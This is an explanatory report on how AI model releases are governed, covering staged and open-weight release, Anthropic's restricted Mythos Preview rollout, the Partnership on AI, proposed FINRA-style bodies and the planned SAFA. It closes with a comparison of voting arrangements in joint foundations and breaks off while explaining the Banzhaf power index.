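# Independent foundations run by AI companies and civil society to set model release standards

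## What an AI release standard is and who decides on release today

An AI release standard is a written rule that states what a developer must show, and which safeguards must be in place, before it makes a particular kind of AI model available in a particular way. Today, the companies that build the models mostly write these rules for themselves. One alternative is to have the rules written by a joint foundation, an independent non-profit in which AI companies and civil society groups (rights groups, consumer groups, unions, public-interest research bodies) both hold governing power. The term is unrelated to "foundation model", which means an AI model that learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.

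As of December 2026, no joint foundation appears to have binding power over releases. Three efforts come closest. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together, offers guidance. Stanford researchers proposed a review board in 2022. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

A hypothetical standard might require an outside tester to confirm that a developer's filters stop 99% of a fixed set of attack requests before the developer sells access to a model that can break into computers unaided. The same test would be worth very little if the developer published the model for anyone to download, because whoever downloaded it could remove the filters. A standard therefore depends heavily on the type of release it covers.

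### What counts as release

Release means making a model available outside the team that built it. A company's own staff usually get a new model first. This internal use is a borderline case of release, but it carries its own risks because a model working on company systems can damage them. A few selected users may get access next, under contract. A paid interface opens the model to many more people, who send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back through a website or an API (application programming interface, a channel through which other software can send requests). With open weights, the developer publishes the model's numerical parameters. Anyone with enough computing power can then run or alter the model, and nobody can take it back.

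Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes six levels of release: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's servers, open through an API, downloadable, and fully open, which includes the training data and code. Staged release is more a way of moving along this scale than a point on it. More open releases let outsiders study a system more fully but leave the developer with less control. For a standard-setter, the important distinction is between API access and downloads. A developer can monitor, limit and cut off people who use a model through an API, but not people who have their own copy. Solaiman adds that vetting who may download a model is unreliable because researchers share files. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

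A position on a scale leaves out most of the circumstances of a release. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues divided a release decision into four questions: what to release, to whom, when, and how. They were considering only access for outside researchers, but the questions apply well enough to commercial releases.

"What" includes the model itself and the means of building another, such as code, training data, computing power or a technical paper. A sufficiently detailed paper can amount to releasing the model, at least to readers who can afford to follow its method. "To whom" ranges from trusted colleagues, through applicants whom the developer approves, to the general public. "When" depends partly on the model's own safety results and partly on outside circumstances, such as which other models already exist. Liang and colleagues proposed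 an early form of release standard here, in which access should widen to the public only after some time for analysis and once the model has met a safety standard. "How" covers what happens after release. Users need a way to report faults, and the developer should tell them when it changes or withdraws the model.

The first well-known staged release was that of GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs but was tiny by present standards. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 in four sizes, from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters, and at first published only the smallest. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explained that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter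 version in May, the 774-million one in August and the largest in November.

OpenAI used the delay to study how the model might be misused. It gave four research institutions access under legal agreements. Cornell University studied how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied what terrorists and extremists might do with the model. OpenAI also monitored online forums, where it found some discussion of misuse but very little ability to carry it out. It conceded that state-backed groups are much harder to observe, so it is unclear from this episode whether the delay prevented harm or there was little harm to prevent.

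OpenAI could withhold its own GPT-2 weights, but it could not stop others from publishing similar models. Students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University had meanwhile rebuilt GPT-2 independently. The Munich student, Connor Leahy, planned to publish his copy but decided against it after talking to researchers. The Brown group published a similar model, in part to show that it could be done.

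### The developer decides

Solaiman wrote in 2023 that the organisations developing AI systems largely determined how to release them, and that no standards body existed to form a consensus. Developers still largely make these decisions themselves. The major developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Each developer applies its framework to its own models.

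Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 shows how this works. Mythos Preview was a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs of its abilities worried the company enough that, for the first time, it set aside 24 hours to check whether a model might cause damage on internal systems before letting staff use it widely. Internal use began on 24 February. In testing, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them, without human help.

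On 7 April Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms restricted them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic hoped that defenders could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable.

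This very conspicuous act of restraint rested on the judgement of Anthropic's leadership. According to a footnote in the system card, the company's safety framework, which it calls voluntary, did not require the decision, and the assessment under the framework found that catastrophic risks remained low. Presumably the leadership could have made the opposite decision without breaking any rule it had written.

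Anthropic also chose who got the head start. Solaiman had pointed out three years earlier that restricted access leaves the critical decisions with the developer and so adds to the concentration of power. Simon Willison, a software developer outside the partner group, thought the security risks were credible and the extra time for trusted teams was "a reasonable trade-off". That seems right, but people who agree with this decision may still not want a single company to make the next one.

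In the system card, Anthropic said it found it alarming that the world was heading towards superhuman systems "without stronger mechanisms in place for ensuring adequate safety across the industry". The Glasswing announcement suggested that an independent third-party body could host large cybersecurity projects, which is a narrower job than setting release standards. By October 2026 Anthropic had turned the arrangement into three tiers of access that security teams could apply for, but it still ran the programme.

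### What governments require

The law mostly regulates what developers disclose and how they manage risk, but it leaves the final release decision to them.

In the United States, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency determines which models qualify, using a classified testing process. A developer that takes part can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which happens before public release. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The White House Accord, which companies signed that September, is also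 voluntary.

Two states have gone further on disclosure. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which was amended in March 2026 to bring it into line with California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Both cover models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The heavier duties fall on "large" developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page gives both the threshold and this definition.

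AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* set almost identically worded requirements for large developers. A developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time it deploys a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the part outside evaluators played in them. "Catastrophic" means, roughly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. The developer must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks it has assessed from internal use of its models.

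Neither law sets a standard that a model must meet. Each developer writes and publishes its own, and breaks the law if it doesn't follow it. The developer may change its standard if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* gives California's maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can pursue. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. An earlier version of the California bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

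Both states' laws use the term "deploy" for release. It covers letting an outsider use a model, alter it, copy it or combine it with other programs, but excludes access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A private standard-setter would need to notice this exclusion, because much of the research access that Liang and colleagues meant by "release" would not count as deployment. The Glasswing partners' access probably would, because they were using Mythos Preview to repair their own software.

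Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, including by simulating attacks on them, to assess and reduce the risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the models secure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers that do not comply, but providers do not need its approval before putting a general-purpose model on the market.

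### Why caution is hard to practise alone

Liang and colleagues did not expect developers to agree on release, but they thought it was a problem for each to set its policy independently. One reason was that a single developer could release a powerful, unsafe model and seriously harm people who had no part in the decision.

Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance in a given year of releasing something dangerous without proper checks. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If one developer becomes perfectly careful, the chance only falls to 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. These numbers are made up, but with any similar ones, most of the danger to the public is outside any one company's control.

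The careful developer also bears the whole cost of its caution, losing months of sales and possibly customers to a rival that did not wait. Liang and colleagues, citing earlier work by the researcher Amanda Askell and others, called this a collective-action problem, in which companies underinvest in responsible development because they have strong economic reasons to move quickly. Each company might prefer that everyone test thoroughly and still cut its own testing short. A common standard could change that calculation, but only if a developer can trust its rivals to follow it.

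How much a developer loses to competitors by waiting to release a model is less certain. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back without any common standard, and it planned to charge participants once up to $100 million in free credits had run out, so a restricted release can still earn money. Waiting can also harm the public, because outside researchers need access to a model to find faults its developer missed. The Glasswing partners likewise needed access to Mythos Preview to repair flaws with its help. A sensible release standard would have to cover when to hold a model back, who gets early access and on what terms.

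### Four kinds of rule-making body

Several kinds of private organisation write industry rules, and people easily confuse them. The organisations differ mainly in who votes on the rules and what makes companies follow them.

A trade association is a body that the companies in an industry fund and govern. It may write a code of conduct for its members, but they can usually escape it by leaving. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023, is close to this type.

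The best-known formal standards organisation is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies. Its expert committees draft standards by consensus, and anyone may adopt them. ISO does not inspect or punish companies, but companies must follow its standards when a contract, a customer or a law requires it.

A self-regulatory organisation makes and enforces rules for its members, often under a government agency. For American brokers this is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees. A firm generally has to join FINRA to deal with the public as a broker, and FINRA can fine or expel its members.

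In a joint foundation, companies share control with civil society groups, which can block rules as well as comment on them. The Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for responsible forestry, divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers, each with a third of the vote. Forest owners join its scheme by choice, often because timber buyers ask for the label. A joint foundation could in principle also act as a self-regulatory organisation if a government backed it with law.

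## Review bodies proposed and created for AI, 2016 to 2026

Companies and civil society groups have shared the board of the Partnership on AI for almost ten years, but that board has never had power over model releases. Later proposals would give a review body more power but mostly leave civil society out of its governance.

### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Google's subsidiary DeepMind founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 as a non-profit to study AI and develop good practice. Early in 2017 it added board members from outside the founding companies, including the head of the American Civil Liberties Union in Massachusetts. Companies and charitable foundations fund it. The board decides what the partnership studies and publishes, but it cannot stop a member from releasing a model.

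The partnership came closest to reviewing a release in 2019. Salesforce, a business software company, had trained a language model that let users choose the style of a text with labels such as "Reviews" or "Legal". At 1.63 billion parameters, it was slightly larger than the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI was still holding back. In *CTRL*, the paper that introduced the model, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) argued that voluntary moratoriums had a poor record with technologies that can do both good and harm. They wanted outside opinions, so they asked experts at the Partnership on AI to review the model before release.

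The Salesforce team also tried to imagine how people might misuse the model. It published the model with a code of conduct, which it admitted had no legal force, and some of the questions it had discussed, which came from early drafts of Partnership on AI documents. It asked users to describe by email how they were using the model.

Salesforce then released every version it had trained. Keskar and colleagues do not report what the reviewers advised or whether the advice changed anything. The episode shows that a company can consult outsiders before a release without much trouble, but not what would have happened if the reviewers had objected. Presumably Salesforce could have released the models anyway. The release also weakened the case for OpenAI's caution, because a larger model was now free to download.

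Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the partnership in October 2020. It wrote in its resignation letter that it had not seen the partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. It also thought civil society's role in the partnership was shrinking. Access Now favoured banning facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, a position that was hard for an organisation with many technology companies as members to adopt.

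This is one departing member's account, and other rights groups stayed, but Access Now's complaint fits the partnership's design. A civil society group could attend meetings, help write documents and even sit on the board, but it could not compel a company to do anything.

Three years later, the partnership produced its most relevant work, guidance on how to release foundation models. After about a year of meetings and workshops, Partnership on AI (2023) published the guidance on 24 October 2023, a week before the British government's AI safety summit, and invited public comment until 15 January 2024.

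The partnership named eleven of the institutions whose people it had consulted since April 2023. Seven were AI developers or parts of them: Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other four were research and policy institutes, such as the Alan Turing Institute in London. The list included no union, consumer group or rights group, though Esha Bhandari, an ACLU lawyer, sat on the partnership's steering committee for safety-critical AI. She called the guidance a critical contribution, but also wrote that updated regulation was urgently needed for harms that automated systems had already caused.

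Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* works as a questionnaire on a website. The developer first picks one of three types of model:

- a specialised model with a narrow purpose, such as a music generator
- an advanced or general-purpose model, which includes chatbots, image generators and scientific models
- a frontier model, which goes well beyond the current state of the art

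A developer that is unsure should pick the more capable type. It then picks a type of release: open access (which includes the weights), restricted access through an API or a hosted service, closed development inside the company, or a research release meant to demonstrate an idea. Finally, it says whether the release is a major update to an existing model. The website returns a list of practices for that combination, divided into a suggested minimum and further recommendations.

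For a music generator with open weights, the minimum includes testing the model for harmful outputs and publishing a "key ingredient list" that covers its computing power, architecture and approach to training data. The developer should also build in safety features that users cannot easily remove, and pay data labelers more than the local living wage. A further recommendation is to retrain the model before publishing it, as an attacker might, to see whether its safety features survive.

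Tying the practices to the type of release improved on general principles, and a joint foundation could borrow the method. But the guidance still falls short of a release standard. It calls for developers to run tests and "address identified risks", but it sets no result that a model must achieve, and it calls on each developer to write its own guidelines on when a model should not be released.

The categories are also out of date. One test for a frontier model is whether its provider lets it execute commands or act directly in the real world. In 2023 the partnership could list ChatGPT and Claude as examples of the middle category. Both now work as agents that run commands on computers, so a developer applying this test today would have to put most leading commercial models in the frontier category, whether or not they were ahead of their rivals.

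There is little evidence that developers adopted the guidance. When it came out, Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president at Meta and vice-chair of the partnership's board, called it one of the most comprehensive frameworks for releasing models openly. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft praised the way companies and non-profits had written it together, but neither he nor Pineau promised that their company would follow it. Partnership on AI described the guidance as voluntary, and developers that use it classify their own models and judge their own compliance. Large developers now publish test results with their models, as the guidance recommends, but some did so before 2023 and California has since made a report compulsory, so it would be hard to trace any particular decision back to the partnership.

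### The Stanford review board

The board that Liang and colleagues proposed at Stanford in May 2022 would have looked at individual decisions. Its members would come from universities, industry and civil society. They would advise on which outside researchers should get access to a developer's model, in five steps:

1. The developer announces which models are available and which research on them it considers most important.
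2. A researcher submits a short proposal, two or three pages long, with the aims of the work, the type of access it needs and a plan for ethical and security risks.
3. At least three members of the board, one of them from the developer, review the proposal and may question the researcher. The chairs then recommend approving, rejecting or deferring it.
4. The developer makes the final decision.
5. If it approves, it gives the researcher access.

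Liang and colleagues expected norms to emerge from a series of decisions, each about a particular researcher, model and purpose, much as case law does, and did not try to write general rules in advance. They thought it easier to reason about the risks of one project than about "openness" in general, which seems right. But a body of cases takes time to build, and a ruling about one model may be of little use in judging a much stronger one a year later.

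Under this scheme, the developer chooses which models to offer, helps to review the proposals and can overrule the board. The only pressure on it to follow the board's recommendations is publicity, because the wider community could see when it had departed from them. Liang and colleagues hoped that the discussion would sometimes change the developer's mind.

The proposal gives developers a large role because a board that excluded them might get nothing done and lose touch with how the technology works. But a board they dominated would neither win nor deserve public trust, so the proposal calls for a "pragmatic balance" between the two. It does not specify the number of seats or who would pay.

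The board's remit was also narrow, covering only research access. It would probably not have reviewed even Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, because the partner companies were not proposing research. No such board appears to have been set up.

### Bodies for industry alone

Member companies govern and fund the Frontier Model Forum, which has no civil society members. Amazon and Meta joined the four founding companies in 2024. The Forum publishes technical guidelines on safety and gives members a way to share information about threats, but it does not approve or block releases. Its documents may matter more than its powers, since Google has suggested that a future regulator could base some of its rules on them.

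The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, has had its own AI body, the Appia Foundation, since June 2026. Companies that join a Linux Foundation project usually pay an annual fee, and those that pay the most usually get seats on the project's governing board. If Appia follows that pattern, civil society groups could contribute to its work but would not share control of it, even though it is called a foundation.

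### The FINRA model

In 2026, the leading American developers began to argue for a body much stronger than a forum. Their usual model was FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation, which the SEC supervises.

Google's white paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. The industry would fund FARO, which would write binding rules for its members. A federal agency, perhaps the Commerce Department, would supervise it and could veto its rules. Google preferred a private body because it could pay market salaries, and so hire people who understand the technology, and because it could change its rules faster than a government department.

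The precedents Google cites include the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets rules for the power grid under a federal regulator, and the American Medical Association. The medical association is an odd choice because state medical boards, not the association, license American doctors.

Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. At first, a model could count as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold that California and New York use. Google considers this threshold a poor measure of danger and wants to replace it with a test of whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

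The duties would come in two stages. In the first, each developer would publish its own safety framework and have an independent auditor check once a year that the developer had followed it. Before releasing a substantially new model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework and applied appropriate testing standards. In the second stage, once common technical standards existed, auditors could examine the models themselves against those standards.

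The first stage would add less than it seems to, because a developer with a weak framework could follow it perfectly and get a clean audit, just as it can already comply with California's law. Audits could also find problems late. If a company released a model in February and was audited in December, the auditor would find any breach ten months late. The new element would be that someone outside the company would check its claims. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, and the company could respond to their findings before the report was final. The report would go to the FARO in confidence, so the public would not see the results.

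Google describes a board of independent directors and industry representatives. Google mentions civil society groups among those whose ideas informed the paper, but does not give them seats on the board.

Events that same month gave the companies a reason to want settled rules. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure. The order allowed the government to stop a release without a licensing law. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had vetted, then released it publicly after testing with the Commerce Department.

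Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own plan in July, after months of private briefings to the Trump administration, European officials and other AI companies. He also used FINRA as a starting point, but his proposed body would test each model before release. Developers would at first share frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days in advance, and the body would look for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, they could quickly become compulsory, and models would have to pass before being deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

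This is the only one of these proposals that clearly leads to a check that models must pass before release. A FARO could demand an attestation and audit the developer later, whereas the body Hassabis described could eventually fail a model. It would also cover every frontier model, including foreign ones and those with open weights. Covering foreign models with open weights looks difficult, because an American rule could stop cloud companies from hosting a model that had failed the tests but could hardly stop people from downloading the weights from a server abroad.

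Hassabis wanted most of the board to be independent, with winners of the Turing Award (computer science's highest honour) and other recognised experts serving alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The independent experts would not answer to AI companies, but civil society would not control them either. Groups of workers, consumers or patients could not replace an expert who ignored them.

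Most of the money would come from industry. Hassabis said this was because the body would need world-class staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). He hoped to have it running before the end of the year.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a government agency, patterned on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block unsafe models. Axios observed that the two men agreed that Washington should regulate them and differed mainly over who should hold the authority.

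### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The White House drafted an executive order for a joint public-private regulator, but the order had stalled by the end of the summer. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

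The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies began their discussions before Amodei called publicly on 12 September for coordinated testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on an idea that came from Hassabis. By then Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, had accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. In a blog post quoted by The Straits Times, Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but questioned who would draw them up, who would have a say and who would benefit.

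On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. The name SAFA is tentative. Almost everything publicly known about the design comes from unnamed people who spoke to this one outlet, and the details may well have changed since.

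SAFA's four planned functions are to support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, work out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted that the center had the resources to keep up.

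SAFA's powers are much less clear. Stan notes that the companies had not set out how SAFA would enforce anything, and there is no report that it could stop a member from releasing a model that had failed a test. Without that power, SAFA would resemble FINRA only in its organisational structure. In the opinion article *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) argues that FINRA's self-regulation works because the SEC backs it, and that SAFA has no equivalent backing.

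Its coverage would be incomplete as well. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment, but the working group did not expect Meta or most open-source developers to be in the first round. They could join later if their models became capable enough. Suppose five hypothetical developers each have a 10% chance a year of a dangerous release. If three of them joined SAFA and became perfectly careful, the chance of at least one dangerous release in a year would fall from about 41% to 1 − 0.9^2, or 19%. That is a much larger reduction than any single company could achieve, but nearly half of the original risk would remain with the two developers outside SAFA.

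Some people in the industry worried that SAFA's rules would become a barrier to smaller competitors and open-source developers, who had no part in writing them. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public fears by creating a new organisation.

None of the reports mentions a role for civil society in governing SAFA. The candidates for chief executive or chair reportedly included two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. The candidate closest to civil society was Beth Barnes, a possible science adviser, who runs METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Paul Christiano, another possible science adviser, sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The companies had not yet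 approached everyone on the list. An adviser chosen by the companies would be less independent than a member whom outside groups elect and the companies cannot remove.

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that SAFA has launched, and it has not published a charter or a list of members. On 29 September, its sponsors signed the White House Accord together with Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord commits the signatories to independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. They will therefore probably choose their auditors before SAFA exists to certify any and before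 anyone has agreed on what the auditors should check.

The table compares the main bodies and proposals.

| Body | Founders or proposers | Who governs | Who pays | What it may decide | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI (2016) | Six technology companies | Board from companies and non-profits | Companies and charitable foundations | Its own research and voluntary guidance | Active |
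| Stanford review board (2022) | Liang and colleagues | Members from universities, industry and civil society | Not specified | Advice on research access; the developer decides | Apparently never set up |
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Member companies | Member companies | Voluntary technical guidelines | Active |
| FARO (June 2026) | Google | Independent directors and industry | Industry | Binding rules and audits, under a federal agency | Proposal |
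| Hassabis's standards body (July 2026) | Demis Hassabis | Majority-independent board | Mostly industry | Voluntary tests at first, later a compulsory pass | Led to the SAFA talks |
| SAFA (reported September 2026) | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Undecided; no civil society role reported | The companies | Standards, incident reporting, certifying auditors; enforcement unclear | Planned |

### Dividing the work

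These plans mostly give one organisation several jobs. SAFA might end up writing the standards, certifying the auditors and testing the models. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy have proposed an alternative that separates specifications, infrastructure and evaluation.

Such a division could apply to the hypothetical standard for a model that can break into computers. One organisation would write the specification, which would require the developer's filters to stop 99% of a fixed set of attack requests. A second would maintain the infrastructure, such as secure computers for testing unreleased models and a store of attack requests that developers have never seen. The evaluators would then run the test and report the score.

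An organisation that does all of this has a reason to overlook flaws in its own test, because the people best placed to notice them designed it and would have to admit the mistake. Separate evaluators have less to lose by pointing them out. Dividing the work could also make it easier for civil society to take part. A consumer group may have no staff who can attack a language model, but it can argue about whether 99% is good enough and who bears the harm from the other 1%. It could hold real power over the specification without matching the companies' engineers or computing budgets.

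Splitting the work among three organisations requires more coordination. A specification is useless if the infrastructure cannot support the test it requires, and the organisations can blame one another when a dangerous model passes review. Formal separation would not guarantee independence either, since the same few companies could end up paying for all three.

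## How seats and votes are divided between companies and civil society

A civil society group can hold a board seat without changing any decisions. Whether its votes matter depends on how many votes a decision needs and how the other members vote. Founders of joint bodies can choose between three main arrangements: equal numbers of seats for companies and civil society, a majority of seats for independent people with no ties to the industry, or separate chambers that must each agree to a decision.

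A board split equally between companies and civil society is easy to explain, but it can easily deadlock. If each side has six members, a decision needs seven votes, so either side can block the other. Deadlock favors companies that dislike a proposed rule, because without a standard they can keep releasing models under their own rules. Civil society would have the advantage only if the companies had promised not to release a model until the board approved it.

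A neutral chair can break a tie between the two sides. The Bangladesh Accord of 2013, a factory-safety agreement between clothing brands and unions, gave each side equal seats on a steering committee chaired by the International Labour Organization. If such a chair can vote, they decide every question on which the two sides disagree, which gives them as much voting power as either group of six. Both sides would presumably put a lot of effort into choosing the chair.

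### Chambers in the Forest Stewardship Council

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) divides its votes equally among three chambers, however many members each has. Conservation groups belong to the environmental chamber, unions and indigenous peoples' organisations to the social chamber, and forest owners, timber companies and retailers to the economic chamber. FSC then splits each chamber's vote equally between a northern sub-chamber, for members from high-income countries, and a southern one, for everyone else, so each of the six sub-chambers has a sixth of the total vote.

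If 300 northern and 100 southern members of one chamber vote, each southern member's vote counts three times as much as a northern member's, because the two groups have equal weight. Fixed weights also mean that an interest group cannot gain voting power by recruiting members. If 200 more timber companies joined, each company's vote would count for less, and the economic chamber would still have a third of the total vote. An AI foundation would need the same protection, since a large developer could easily persuade a few dozen friendly start-ups to join. Fixed weights would not stop the developer from placing allies in another group's chamber.

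FSC's members first try to reach consensus, which means the absence of sustained opposition and does not require unanimity. If they have to vote, the FSC statutes set three conditions for a motion to pass:

- members with more than half of the voting power in each chamber take part, in person or by proxy
- a simple majority in each chamber votes in favour, leaving out abstentions
- two thirds of the total voting power is in favour, again leaving out abstentions

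Of the last two conditions, the chamber rule prevents two chambers from overruling the third. Two united chambers have 66.67% of the total vote, just above the 66.66% overall threshold that FSC gave in its instructions for a later assembly. The two-thirds rule blocks motions with only modest support. A motion with 60% in every chamber fails, but one with 80% in two chambers and 55% in the third passes, with about 72% overall.

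A sub-chamber has no formal veto, but it can block a motion if all its members vote against it. For example, if every southern member of the social chamber votes against a motion and every northern member votes for it, the chamber splits evenly and the motion fails, even if everyone else, with five sixths of the total vote, supports it.

Control of the agenda also matters. Under the assembly protocol of FSC (2019), a committee screens the motions, can return them for revision, and must send the board a final list at least three months before members meet. The list names each motion's proposer and seconder. Anyone interested may watch the assembly, but only members may speak, propose motions or vote.

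The chambers would be harder to define for AI. A university laboratory that runs on free computing credits from a developer might belong with civil society or with industry, and a hospital that buys AI models fits neither group well. A north–south split would also work oddly in a company chamber, because a handful of southern developers might have half the votes. FSC's method protects whichever groups its founders recognised, so the founders of an AI body would have to settle these questions before anyone voted.

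### FINRA's public majority

According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), its board has 22 to 25 members: the chief executive, ten people from the industry, and 11 to 14 public governors. A public governor must have no material business relationship with a broker or dealer. FINRA does not divide the public seats among interest groups, and this rule does not require public governors to represent investors or anyone else.

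The arrangement goes back to a scandal at FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which regulated brokers and also owned the Nasdaq stock market. The SEC (1996) found that Nasdaq dealers had kept the gap between their buying and selling prices artificially rigid, at investors' expense. They quoted many shares almost only in steps of 25 cents. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares would pay $250 with a gap of 25 cents, compared with $125 with a gap of 12.5 cents. Some dealers retaliated against others who offered better prices.

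NASD had information about this by 1990 but did not investigate it properly. The SEC attributed NASD's failures partly to the "undue influence" of Nasdaq dealers in its regulatory work. NASD settled without admitting or denying the findings of misconduct, and agreed to 14 undertakings.

The SEC's August 1996 order required "at least fifty percent" public and non-industry members on NASD's board and several committees. This is slightly less than the public majority that Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) traces to this settlement. NASD had already reorganised itself after a review by a committee under the former senator Warren Rudman, and a plan that the SEC published in July 1996 required a non-industry majority, though only two of those members had to be "public".

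The order also gave NASD's regulatory staff sole discretion over what to investigate and prosecute, and removed committees of member firms from those decisions. This change may have mattered more than the division of board seats. Because NASD made all these changes at about the same time, it would be hard to tell whether the board's composition caused any later improvement.

On 2 November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let it end the public majority on its board, Bureaucracy Times reports. The board would have 13 to 20 members, with one or two more industry governors than public ones. The chief executive would keep a separate seat. Industry could also have a majority on the nominations, finance and regulatory policy committees, but the audit committee would keep its public majority and public chair.

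If the chief executive also votes, industry has a majority when it holds two more seats than the public governors, but not when it holds only one more. With seven industry governors, five public governors and the chief executive, industry has seven of 13 votes. With ten industry governors, nine public governors and the chief executive, it has ten of 20 and needs one more vote for a majority.

FINRA argues that the proposed change would make its board more efficient and better able to draw on industry expertise. It says NASD's sale of Nasdaq in 2006 removed the conflict behind the old safeguards, and that professional staff and the SEC would still protect its independence. The sale ended one conflict, since FINRA no longer runs a market whose dealers it polices. But the SEC had blamed the dealers' influence over their regulator, and brokers still have reasons to want a lenient regulator. AI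 developers would have the same reasons. Hassabis's plan for an AI standards body calls for a mostly independent board, which is closer to FINRA's current board than to the one FINRA's managers want.

### What one vote can change

A group's number of seats can be a poor guide to its power. Consider a board of 12, with five members from companies, three from civil society and four independents, where each group always votes as a bloc. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures each bloc's power across all possible coalitions. A bloc is decisive in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. The bloc's index is the number of coalitions in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of those numbers for all blocs.

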